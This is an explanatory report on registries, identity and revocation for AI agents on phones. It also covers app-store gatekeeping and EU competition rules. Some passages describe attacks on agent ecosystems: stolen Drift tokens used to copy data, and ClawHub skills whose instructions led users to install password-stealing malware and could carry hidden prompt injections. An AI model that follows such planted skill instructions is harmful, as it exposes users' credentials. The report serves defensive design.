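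The cascade also makes mistakes more harmful. If a company's main agent has created 500 helpers, one wrong decision by the registry stops all 501 agents. The registry should therefore check how many agents depend on a card before revoking it.

### Tasks already in progress

Revoking a card may not stop work that the agent has already started. Suppose Larkstay's agent has reserved a room and asked a payment company to charge Mei at midnight. If the registry revokes the card at eleven, the payment company may still make the charge, because it accepted the request while the card was valid.

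*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a message waiting at another company can still trigger an agent's action even after the agent's task is reported as cancelled, its access token is invalid and its program has closed.

Their solution has four steps:

1. The system retires the old authorisation, so nobody can use it to start new work.
2. Every outside service involved installs a block against later actions under that authorisation.
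3. Each service reports what it accepted before the block and what is still unfinished.
4. A coordinator compares the messages that services sent with those that others received, to find any still on their way.

The coordinator reports that the work has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that its status is unknown. It never treats a missing reply as confirmation that the work has stopped. Work that also has a valid authorisation from somebody else can continue, but only after the system has switched it to that authorisation.

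Zhu and Wang tested the idea in a small simulation without real outside services. The late action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authorisation. The system rejected it in two runs that also used the block, and in two more that involved a restart and an outdated process. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it depends on every service cooperating. If the payment company offers no way to block or query a charge, the coordinator can only report that the outcome is unknown.

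The phone's response should depend on how far the task has gone. If the agent has only proposed a payment, the kernel can discard the proposal. If the agent has sent the payment and received no reply, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a record of the request, the unknown result and the authorisation behind it. An agent that takes over the booking can then check whether Mei has already paid before it tries again.

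In Singla's draft, the registry marks a revoked agent's unfinished tasks as failed and, where possible, starts actions to reverse them. The "failed" label could mislead people if the payment succeeded. Reversal is also awkward when only the revoked agent could cancel the room. The kernel could allow the agent one last request to cancel, with no other access, or give Mei the booking number so that she can cancel the room herself.

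An agent that never restarts could keep working after its card is revoked, unless the kernel also cancels its session token. Aura's session tokens last as long as the agent's program keeps running, and InterSAGE checks the card when a session begins. Zou and colleagues specify that replacing an agent's key ends its active sessions, but they do not specify this for an ordinary revocation.

### What revocation cannot undo

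In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat service owned by Salesloft. The tokens let Drift read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used business database. Google's security researchers found that the attackers used the tokens to copy data from many companies from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

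Revoking Drift's tokens closed the attackers' way into Salesforce, but they kept the records they had taken. They had also searched those records for passwords and keys to other services, such as a cloud password that a customer had pasted into a support message. Revoking the tokens could not cancel these credentials, so the affected companies had to replace them themselves.

Revoking Larkstay's agent could leave the same kind of problem. Suppose Mei had let the company connect to her email account to find flight times, and Larkstay stored the access token on its own server. When the registry revokes the agent's card, her phone stops working with the agent, but the server can still read her email. Only Mei or her email provider can withdraw that token. Aura's kernel could use its log to list the accounts and data that the agent had used on the phone, with instructions for disconnecting each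 account. It could not list anything that Larkstay had obtained through its own website.

Even after revocation, Larkstay can continue to offer the agent through a website or on devices that do not use the registry if the agent's language model and most of its code run on the company's servers. Larkstay can also keep Mei's travel dates, location and payment history. A registry could require developers to delete such data after a revocation, but it cannot check every copy on a company's servers, and a developer who stole the data has little reason to comply.

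## Central, federated and distributed registries

So far, Larkstay has dealt with a single registry that vets it, signs its agent's cards and withdraws them. Aura doesn't require a single registry. Zou and colleagues write that phone makers and other "stakeholders" could run the registry as one body or as a federation, and *InterSAGE* adds a shared ledger as a third possibility, but neither paper explains how several registries would divide the work. Splitting the registry limits the damage from one operator's mistake only if each registry can sign for its own agents and no others. Under any of these structures, a registry that issues a separate card to every user also accumulates a record of who uses which agent, most of which it doesn't need.

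### What a single registry gains and risks

A single registry can apply the same rule to every developer. A developer it rejects cannot try a more lenient registry, and a ban covers every phone. Phones also need only one root key and can collect all revocations from one place.

The disadvantage is that nothing else in the system can correct the registry's mistakes. In *AgentKernel*, Zou and colleagues count the registry as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for any of the guarantees to hold. If a fraudster bribes an employee to approve a false Larkstay, every phone will accept the impostor's card, because the signature is genuine. A thief with the root key could get a false card accepted without an employee's help. An outage or a badly written policy would also affect every phone at once.

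It is also hard to stop trusting a registry that has no competitors. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false website certificates, and somebody used a false certificate for Google's sites to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. They could drop it because its customers could get certificates elsewhere. If the only agent registry failed as badly, phones would have to keep trusting it or stop using third-party agents.

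Pautsch and colleagues recall that the removal of left-pad, a trivial package on the JavaScript registry npm, disrupted thousands of projects that relied on it. They want an agent registry to log every change in an agent's status, with a date and a reason, and to distinguish outdated agents from revoked ones. This wouldn't prevent a mistaken removal, but people who depend on the agent could find out what had happened.

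### Several registries under one root

Suppose that 50 registries share the work, and that each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year (an invented figure). If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If phones accept a card for any agent from any of the 50 registries, the chance that somebody can impersonate every agent is 39% each year, compared with 1% for a single registry. Website certificates work roughly like this, which is why a small Dutch certificate authority could endanger Google's users. If each registry can sign only for its own agents, one breach exposes about 2% of them. The average damage is then the same as with a single registry, but no one breach affects everybody.

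Zhang and colleagues build this restriction into agents' names. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain. In their design, a root body keeps a list of approved registries, each with its own suffix. An agent from abc.com that registers under atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. Search services called resolvers copy the root's list and the registries' data, and answer requests such as "find an agent that books hotels". A resolver can reject an agent whose suffix doesn't belong to the registry that vouches for it.

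CNNIC gave a company signing power without such limits, and in 2015 the company issued false certificates for Google's sites. Google and Mozilla then stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC.

Even with suffixes, a careless registry could enrol an impostor as Larkstay under its own suffix, and a search for hotel agents might then return both the impostor and the real Larkstay. The root can expel that registry and notify the resolvers, but this also cuts off the honest developers who registered there, who would have to enrol elsewhere under new names.

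*AONA* (2026), another federated design, has the root co-sign each agent's credential. This could catch a registry that approves an impostor, provided the root repeats the identity checks. But the root then has to take part in every registration, so an outage at the root would stop all registrations. Drake's IETF draft also models its division of labour on the domain name system.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one, and it handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. It reviewed each agent's name in 4 milliseconds, so no person can have been involved. Vetting a company takes far longer, and registries under the same root could differ widely in how carefully they do it. A federation would therefore need common vetting rules, a shared list of banned developers and a deadline for passing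 on revocations. The tests measured performance and did not include a dishonest registry.

### Names tied to web domains

Some systems identify Larkstay by the web domain it already controls. A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard Google introduced for communication between agents, does not require a registry. Larkstay publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website that lists the agent's skills and explains how to log in. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compared five such systems in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* and found that A2A relies on the website's ordinary certificate to identify the server. Anyone with a website can publish a card, and no central body can withdraw it.

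Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a registration authority and a public log. In the original 2025 design, Huang and colleagues put an agent's ability and provider into its name, as in `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. They suggested that a governing body decide who could call itself AcmeCorp. The project's current site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, uses names such as `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`, which no longer include a field for what the agent can do. Whoever controls example.com controls the name, so the project can rely on the existing domain system to settle ownership.

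ANS is now a Linux Foundation project. Developers can run its registration authority and its log on their own computers, but the specifications are still drafts.

Control of a domain is weaker evidence than a company's papers. For a few dollars, a fraudster can buy a domain that resembles Larkstay's. If Larkstay forgets to renew its own domain, the next owner can register agents under the company's name.

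### How a public log exposes a false credential

ANS and Zhang and colleagues' design both use a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed. A strict version would work like this:

1. Before issuing a credential, the registry sends it to the log.
2. The log adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a signed receipt.
3. Phones refuse any credential without a valid receipt.
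4. Larkstay runs a program that reads new entries and looks for the company's name.
5. If the program finds a key that Larkstay didn't create, the company complains and the registry revokes the credential.

Because of the third step, an impostor cannot use a false credential without making it public. The receipt can include proof that the entry is in the tree. For a log of 200 million entries, the proof contains 28 hashes and is about 900 bytes long, so a phone can check it without downloading the log.

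The log accepts any entry the registry has properly signed, even if the entry is wrong. Often only Larkstay can tell that a key isn't its own. The impostor's agent works normally until the company notices and the registry acts.

An unauthorized certificate may go unnoticed for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, even though it runs a log-monitoring service itself. A small agent developer would be even less likely to keep watch, so the registry should automatically alert every contact on file.

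A dishonest log operator could also show Larkstay a list without the false entry and show phones another list that includes it. To catch this, independent observers must compare the signed summaries that the operator gives to different parties. The log protects only those who check it. Zhang and colleagues define three levels of authentication, and the basic level does not check the log, so a credential that was never logged could still pass.

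Aura's cards are a poor fit for such a log. If a million people installed Larkstay's agent, the log would contain a million genuine entries with different keys, and Larkstay couldn't easily pick out a false one. The entries could also reveal who had installed the agent. It would be better to log developer keys and manifests, because there are far fewer of them. Larkstay would then notice if somebody enrolled a second key in its name, but it wouldn't notice if the registry issued a false card for one phone.

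### Directories without a central operator

AGNTCY, an open project that began at Cisco, spreads its agent directory over many servers. Each record's name is its own SHA-256 hash, so a server cannot alter a record and keep its name valid. Each server holds part of a shared index. A search first looks up a skill, such as hotel booking, to find the hashes of matching records, then looks up each hash to find the servers that have a copy. If one server fails, a client can get the record from another server that has a copy.

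Singh and colleagues, three of whom work at Cisco, acknowledge that the directory has one central element. It uses Sigstore, a public signing service with its own root of trust, to show who published a record. They suggest that records could also go on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

Revocation is harder to distribute than storage. Copying records widely helps with outages, and a matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed, but a harmful agent's record may not have changed either. Somebody has to sign the notice that withdraws it, and phones have to accept the same signers, which brings back a root authority of some kind.

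In *InterSAGE*, Zou and colleagues explain that their earlier system, BlockA2A, recorded agents' identities on a blockchain. Transactions were slow and cost money, and every participant needed access to the same ledger, so *InterSAGE* makes the ledger optional.

### Letting users register their agents

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses a central registry, called the Provider, but gives users control over it. A user opens an account with an email address, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is a person. The user then registers each agent on each device and writes a contact policy, which might allow any calendar agent at company.com to obtain up to ten contact keys.

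When another agent wants to reach Mei's, the Provider checks her policy and hands over a one-time key that Mei supplied earlier. Her agent uses it to issue a token that is valid for a limited time and number of requests. Later messages go directly between the two agents. If each token allows Q requests, an agent that makes m requests has to return to the Provider

⌈m / Q⌉ times

where the brackets mean rounding up. A hundred requests need ten visits if Q is 10, but only two if Q is 50. A larger Q reduces delays and tells the Provider less about who is talking to whom, but an attacker who hijacks the agent can also make more requests before returning for another key. If the Provider went offline, agents with unused tokens could continue, while others would have to wait.

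Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on SAGA, which stopped seven at the expected step. In the eighth, the attacker already had a valid token and could use it until it ran out. With agents on different continents and Q set to 10, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. *MAGIQ* (2026) uses a similar registration procedure with post-quantum keys.

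Only Mei can deactivate her own agents, though other users can block them from making contact. This protects developers from some of the false complaints described earlier, since a rival who deceives one user affects only that user's agents. But stopping a popular agent that turns harmful takes much longer, because each owner has to find out and act. The design could have several Providers, but Syros and colleagues leave the rules for their cooperation to later work.

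### How the existing systems compare

The MCP Registry is a central catalogue of servers that give agents access to tools. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a publisher logs in with a GitHub account and must also prove control of a web domain to use a name based on it. The catalogue contains only descriptions of the servers. Their code stays in older registries such as npm, which the catalogue relies on to keep the code secure. Apps copy the catalogue and serve users from the copy, so deleting an entry from the catalogue doesn't immediately remove it from the copies.

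Microsoft Entra Agent ID lets an organisation list its agents in the same service that manages its employees' logins, and set rules for what the agents may access. Amazon made a comparable product, AWS Agent Registry, generally available on 31 August 2026, according to Forkast. It searches a company's cloud accounts for agents, which is useful because 92% of the security and IT chiefs of large companies in a 2026 survey lacked a full view of the agents on their networks.

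Windows has an on-device registry of agent connectors, the MCP servers that agents use to reach a PC's apps and files. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that publishers would have to sign their code and declare the privileges it needs, and that a connector could not change its tool descriptions while running. A public preview followed in November 2025.

The table describes the MCP Registry, A2A, Entra and Windows as they stood in 2025.

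| System | Who may register | Key in hardware? | Capabilities | Who can revoke | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aura (design) | Vetted developers | Required | Declared, and enforced on the phone | The registry | A fingerprint, if the agent shows it |
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account | Not required | Described only | The catalogue's maintainers | Whatever the app shows |
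| A2A Agent Cards | Anyone with a website | Not required | Described only | The publisher | Whatever the app shows |
| Agent Name Service | Anyone who controls a domain | No stated rule | Left to each application | The registration authority | Whatever the app shows |
| Entra Agent ID | An organisation, for its own agents | Not required | Access rules enforced | The organisation's administrators | Little, as it is a tool for administrators |
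| Windows on-device registry | Publishers of signed connectors | Only through code-signing rules | Declared, and partly enforced by isolation | Microsoft, an administrator or the PC's owner | Requests for consent |
| SAGA (prototype) | Verified users | Not required | Contacts enforced, other actions not | The agent's owner | Their own agents and contact policy |

Windows comes closest to Aura's rule. The systems that enforce limits on agents' access are those whose operator also controls the device or accounts the agents use. A registry on the open internet can publish what an agent is supposed to do, but another party has to enforce it. According to the ANS site, applications "still decide what a peer may do".

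### ClawHub and open publication

ClawHub, the store for OpenClaw's add-on skills, shows the risk of letting almost anyone publish. At the start of 2026, a publisher needed only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. In February, Koi Security reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills in the store and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. As the store grew to more than 10,000 skills, the count rose to 824, the figure Zou and colleagues cite in *InterSAGE*.

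Most of the ClawHavoc skills looked like ordinary tools for tasks such as trading cryptocurrency or summarising videos. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which on a Mac was a program that steals passwords. A capability manifest would have done little against this on a desktop computer, because the user installed the malware outside the agent. Identity checks might have helped more, because one group would have found it harder to publish 335 skills if each new account had required a verified identity.

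ClawHub then began hiding any skill reported by more than three users and sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. VirusTotal compares the skill's hash with those of known malware and uses a language model to examine the contents. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan finds malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans the rest daily.

The reporting rule is easy to abuse because four people can hide a competitor's skill. The scan is better at catching known malware than skills whose written instructions mislead an agent, and OpenClaw warned that carefully hidden prompt injections could get through. *InterSAGE* cites Cisco's finding that 26% of the skills Cisco analysed had security vulnerabilities. A store that bans malicious publishers would still have to deal with unsafe skills from honest ones.

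### What a registry learns about people

The identifier on each of Aura's cards includes the user's account, so the registry learns if Mei installs an agent for, say, debt advice or fertility treatment. SAGA's Provider learns more: Mei's email address, the network address of each of her agents, and which agents ask to contact them. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the rules but may try to learn from the data it sees.

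An app store already has a record of what its customers install, so a phone maker that runs both the store and the registry learns little new from Aura. The registry is more worrying if a separate body runs it or if it covers several makers' phones, because one database would then list the agents of people who use different app stores.

The simplest remedy is to replace the account in the identifier with a different random number for each agent. The registry's operator could still revoke a single card, but could not immediately tell that two cards belong to Mei. The operator might still work this out from her network address and the times of her requests. A relay run by another company could hide the address, as long as the two companies don't share their records.

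Blind signatures go further by letting the registry sign a number without seeing it. Suppose the registry uses RSA, with public key (N, e) and private key d. The phone chooses a random number r and uses it to disguise the card's number m. All the arithmetic is modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N.

- The phone sends m × rᵉ.
- The registry signs it and returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r.
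- The phone divides by r and gets mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

The registry cannot later match the finished card to the request. It also cannot check whether the card contains the right limits, so it would need a separate signing key for each approved manifest. A phone would use the key to determine which limits apply. The registry would still learn that somebody had requested a card for the debt-advice agent, so the phone would have to prove that it is genuine without identifying Mei. If her phone were stolen, the registry couldn't find her card to revoke it unless she had kept the card's number.

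For phones, it may be better to issue one card per version of an agent than one per user. The registry would sign a card for each version of Larkstay's agent, listing the developer, the code hash and the capability boundary. Mei's phone would download the card, create a key for her copy of the agent, and have the agent kernel certify that key locally. The registry would then have no record of her installation, and everybody with the same version would see the same fingerprint.

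This arrangement makes outside services depend more on the phone. A booking server that receives a message from Mei's agent would have to check the phone's attestation as well as the registry's signature, and the attestation must not contain a serial number that identifies her to every service. The registry also couldn't revoke the copy of an agent on a single stolen phone, so the phone's maker would have to. But the design already requires people to trust the kernel, and the registry could still withdraw a harmful agent from every phone with a single entry.

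## App store power: who must register and who decides

Under Aura, the companies that make phones and operating systems would mainly hold the power to withdraw an agent from every phone. Many of them also offer their own agents, so they would be deciding whether to admit competitors. Google has good arguments for making developers identify themselves but little public evidence that this reduces fraud, and European regulators have begun to limit how platform owners decide which rivals to admit. The most useful safeguard is probably to hold the maker's own agent to the same rules as everyone else's.

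### What the operator of a registry controls

The operator decides whether Larkstay may enrol, which permissions a hotel agent may have, how long the agent stays registered and what Larkstay pays. The operator could charge more than a registration fee. Payments pass through Aura's kernel, so a phone maker could count an agent's sales and take a share of them. Apple and Google already take commissions on digital goods sold in apps, though not usually on hotel rooms.

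A rule can favour the phone's maker without mentioning a rival. Suppose the maker earns commission from a large travel site. A seemingly neutral requirement that agents list in advance every internet domain they will contact keeps out those that compare prices across the open web. If the registry also refused hotel agents access to the calendar on privacy grounds, only the maker's own system agent could find Mei a room near her Friday meeting.

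Admission doesn't bring Larkstay any customers either. In Aura, the system agent picks a helper for each step, and Mei may never see the alternatives. If the system agent sends every hotel request to the travel site that pays the maker, Larkstay's agent can hold a valid card and never receive a booking. Zou and colleagues expect companies to compete, but that depends on how the system agent chooses, which the registration rule doesn't cover.

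Companies that make general assistants have a bigger problem, because Aura has a single system agent, which is built into the operating system. OpenAI could register ChatGPT as an app agent, but ChatGPT could not take Mei's request and call Larkstay's agent itself. The design therefore reserves the most valuable role on the phone for the phone's maker, even if the registry treats every applicant fairly.

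### Apple, OpenAI and Google as gatekeepers

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported on 6 December 2026 that Apple had discussed an App Store for AI agents. *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one idea, in which downloading an iPhone app would also install an agent from the same developer, and Apple's assistant Siri could then call that agent. This resembles Aura's arrangement, in which each app has an agent and the platform maker's own agent is in charge. Apple has not announced such a store.

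Apple's App Store business brings in more than $20 billion a year, and Google pays Apple roughly $20 billion more to be the default search engine on its devices, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Has Discussed an App Store for AI Agents, Bloomberg Reports*. An agent that searches and buys on its own could bypass both the App Store and the default search engine. Tying agents to apps would let Apple collect commission on more purchases. Gurman thinks Apple needs a more ambitious plan, according to MacRumors' *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (2026).

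Apple's rules already restrict what agents can do. In March 2026, Apple began blocking updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software with little or no programming. The rules forbid apps from running code that changes how they or other apps work, according to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026). An agent that writes a small program to finish a task might break the same rule. By May, Apple was designing a way to allow apps with agents into its store, but no details were available.

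OpenAI is building a store inside ChatGPT. In September 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would suggest other companies' apps during a conversation, and that developers' plug-ins would go through a review. People can also use their ChatGPT login in outside apps, starting with 16 partners. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: AI Agents at the App Store Gates* that OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing system like those of the phone stores. The review lets OpenAI decide which developers reach ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but on a phone OpenAI depends on Apple and Google for access to anything outside its own app.

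Google's rules have much the same effect as a registry for agents on Android, though Google has no such registry. Many experimental phone agents work through Android's accessibility services, and Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* bars apps on Google Play from using these services to plan and carry out actions autonomously. The policy still allows fixed scripts, such as "if this happens, do that". It exempts tools built mainly for disabled people, but not general voice assistants, even if they help some users with motor impairments. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) dates the clarified rule to 28 January 2026 and explains that autonomous agents can change settings without permission and get around Android's privacy controls.

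Google offers a safer method called AppFunctions. An app declares functions such as "create note", Android indexes them, and an agent with the right permission can call them. Larkstay could offer "find a room" this way. But Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes the feature as experimental, with full access limited to a small number of apps and system agents. Android also has Computer Control, which lets an agent operate apps in a hidden window. Google reserves it for its own services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

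Each restriction has a reasonable security argument, but together they leave Google's assistant Gemini with abilities that an assistant installed from Google Play can't get.

### The case for compulsory registration

Registration makes it possible to find the person behind a harmful agent, makes it harder for a banned developer to return, and gives phones a single place to check for removed agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that without an identifier, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and a victim may not know whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system. Registration matters even when the developer is honest, because if a hotel review tricks Larkstay's agent, somebody has to be able to reach Larkstay.

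According to the same paper, identifiers are most worthwhile for AI systems that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people. That is an argument for registering agents according to what they can do, since a calculator with no network access can do little that would need investigating.

Google's main evidence for requiring Android developers to register, published with the plan in August 2025, is that it found more than 50 times as much malware from apps downloaded from the internet as from apps on Google Play. This shows that the open internet is the more dangerous source, but not that identity checks explain the difference. Google also scans and reviews apps on Play and removes bad ones, which gives criminals a reason to distribute their apps elsewhere.

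The staged introduction of the checks offers a better test. They began in only four countries, so Google could compare the change in fraud there with the change in similar countries that did not yet have them:

effect = (after − before, with checks) − (after − before, without checks)

Suppose reported fraud fell from 100 to 80 cases per million phones in the four countries and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 10 fewer cases per million, half the drop in the four countries. This estimate could still be misleading at first, because the initial stage covers only seven stores and criminals can move to ordinary websites. A comparison during 2027, as the checks spread to every source of apps, would be more informative.

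### Objections from open-source developers

Keep Android Open, a campaign against Android developer verification, objects that people who have never used Google's store will need Google's approval to share an app normally. It also objects to the fee, the identity check and Google's terms. The campaign believes the scheme gives Google a veto over software outside its store, and urges developers to refuse to register.

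F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, builds many apps from their public code and signs them with its own keys. In 2025, it said that it couldn't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps' identifiers itself would in effect give it exclusive rights to distribute other people's software. An agent registry that recognises one developer key per agent would create the same problem, because the person who writes an open-source agent and the group that packages it are often different.

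Google has made several concessions. It introduced the free accounts for students and hobbyists in August 2026 and later raised their limit from 20 to 50 devices, as Pogorelec reports. It also published a guide for people who maintain apps in open-source stores, and it lets phone owners install unregistered apps after the 24-hour wait described earlier.

These concessions help hobbyists more than they help anonymous developers. A limit of fifty devices is enough for a class or a family, but a popular free app would soon exceed it. The free account still requires a legal name, which a government could demand from Google or steal. Someone who writes an app for protesters under a hostile government may care far more about that risk than about the $25.

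Keep Android Open rejects the waiting procedure as a solution. It overstates its case by maintaining that Android will block *all* apps from unregistered developers, since its own page lists the steps for installing them. Its better argument is that Google controls those steps. Google delivers the procedure through Google Play Services, which it can update separately from Android, so it could lengthen or remove the procedure without a new version of the operating system. The procedure therefore offers limited protection against Google, because it depends on Google's continued goodwill.

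Aura has no such procedure for unregistered agents. The security argument for refusing them is stronger than for ordinary apps, because an agent may act in many other programs. But that argument doesn't justify refusing an unregistered agent that can only read one folder Mei has chosen.

### Doubao and the right to admit an agent

ByteDance's Doubao assistant, released in December 2025 on a phone from ZTE's nubia brand, raised the practical question of who may allow an agent to operate an app. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out when the assistant operated it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that its existing security measures might have been triggered. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's use of WeChat and restricted its use of financial apps and some games.

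The phone's maker had given Doubao system privileges and the phone's owner had chosen to use it, but the apps' owners had not agreed. Their security objection is genuine, because an app can't tell the assistant's taps from malware's. Zou and colleagues also point to a financial motive. Large apps such as WeChat and Taobao earn money by showing people recommendations and advertisements, which an agent skips by going straight to the purchase. The agent also extracts information that these companies would prefer to keep.

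A verifiable identity would settle the security part of the dispute between Doubao and WeChat, because WeChat would no longer have to treat Doubao as possible malware. The same identity could make the commercial part worse, because WeChat could use it to block Doubao without error.

Amazon sued Perplexity in the United States in November 2025 over the same issue. Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, and Amazon accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. Identifying agents helps Amazon enforce whatever rule it prefers, but someone still has to decide which rule is fair.

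Aura mostly favours the app's owner. WeChat would supply its own app agent, declare what that agent may do and leave out anything that threatened its advertising. Mei could not authorise another agent to operate WeChat through the screen. This restriction prevents some attacks on her while also shielding WeChat from competition.

### How far European law lets Google choose its rivals

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers, the companies that run the largest platforms, to give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. A gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's integrity only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them.

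On 16 July 2026, the Commission specified what this means for AI assistants on Android. Google must open 11 features to rival assistants, including activation by voice, access to what is on the screen, and the ability to act in other apps. Rivals' access must be as effective as Gemini's, and Google can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant to get it. Google must comply by August 2027, but has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

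The decision also creates something like a registry. For the following five features, Google may admit only assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity conditions:

- operating other apps through the screen
- calling functions that other apps offer
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
- using the owner's context to make suggestions

Google and independent certifiers will assess applications, each within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and begin accepting applications by 1 May. It may not add commercial requirements.

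Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this part of the decision. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may also suspend an assistant on a "consistent body of evidence" of harm to users, a standard the decision doesn't define. Some admission criteria are just as vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether it is.

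The analysis also finds that the conditions for Android assistants conflict with the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting headphones, watches and other devices to iPhones. The Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies could benefit. It held that the law accepts a defence based on the system's integrity, and that lawmakers had rejected broader ones based on cybersecurity and data protection. It also held that a gatekeeper can't exclude companies for lack of trust, because nobody else can verify that judgement. Yet the Android conditions include whether a developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities, which is partly a judgement about the developer.

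The difference is defensible, because an assistant that can operate every app on a phone is much more dangerous than a pair of headphones. But it gives Google the most discretion over the five features a rival most needs. Delay could matter as much as refusal. A developer that replaced its language model every two months would spend nearly half its time waiting if each replacement needed a new four-week assessment. The Commission's summary doesn't specify when an updated assistant must apply again.

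Several companies and institutes object that the decision goes too far. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's features safely because phone makers vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) warned of accidental recordings by voice-activated assistants and of conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. Both companies have a commercial interest in narrow access, but the risks they describe could still be real. Dirk Auer, quoted in ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), predicts that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants.

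By contrast, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the draft well targeted because it covered the points of access an assistant needs to work at all. On 28 September 2026, Google and its parent company Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The decision still applies during the case unless the court suspends it.

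A registry like Aura's could probably satisfy the decision's certification rules if it published its criteria, decided quickly and didn't charge for access. The single system agent would be much harder to defend, because the Commission wants users to be able to choose a rival agent to take their requests and act across apps, a role Aura reserves for the agent built into the operating system.

The decision also bears on the Doubao dispute. The Commission's summary requires consent from both the app and the user for functions that the app declares, but mentions only the user's consent for operating an app through its screen. If Google follows this wording literally, an assistant may still be able to operate an app through its screen even if the app's company refuses to offer any functions.

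On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy, and €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Walker replied for Google in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that complying would mean dismantling safety protections on Play. A phone maker that forbade Larkstay's agent to mention a lower price on Larkstay's website would risk a similar case.

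### Rules in Japan and the United States

Japan's smartphone competition law, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and to give outside developers access to operating-system features on equal terms. It allows more exceptions than Article 6(7), since a company may restrict access to protect cybersecurity, privacy or children if no less restrictive measure would work. Apple responded by letting iPhone owners in Japan use the side button to start a voice assistant other than Siri, but that assistant doesn't get Siri's access to other apps.

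The United States has no equivalent law, so the limits come from lawsuits. After the game company Epic won an antitrust case against Google, a federal judge ordered Google in 2024 to carry rival app stores inside Google Play for three years. Google could impose security requirements on those stores, but it would have to prove that any challenged requirement was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The two companies proposed a modified order in November 2025. The original burden of proof would suit an agent registry well, because the operator knows why it refused an agent and the developer usually doesn't.

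### Pressure from governments

If one company can stop an agent on every phone, a government that wants it stopped needs to persuade only that company. In September 2021, as a parliamentary election began in Russia, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. In 2024, Apple removed VPN apps, which people use to get around censorship, from its Russian store at the request of the country's internet regulator. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the US Justice Department asked it to.

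In 2022, Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' request, 1,435 of them at China's, according to its transparency report. Many of the apps removed for China were games without a licence that the country requires, so the total doesn't measure political censorship.

Revocation would go further than these removals because it would also disable installed copies. Android users could still install the voting app from elsewhere, but a revoked Aura agent would not work no matter where users got it.

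Governments can also fear a registry that another country controls. *Could Google kick out Russian apps from Android for good* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia is preparing for restrictions on its apps that Google has not announced. Apple set a precedent in 2022 when it removed apps from the Russian technology company VK because of British sanctions. Android users in Russia can get such apps from a domestic store, RuStore, but Google's checks will eventually cover apps from every store on certified phones. If sanctions law prevented Google from verifying a Russian bank, the bank's customers would have to use the procedure for unregistered apps to install its app.

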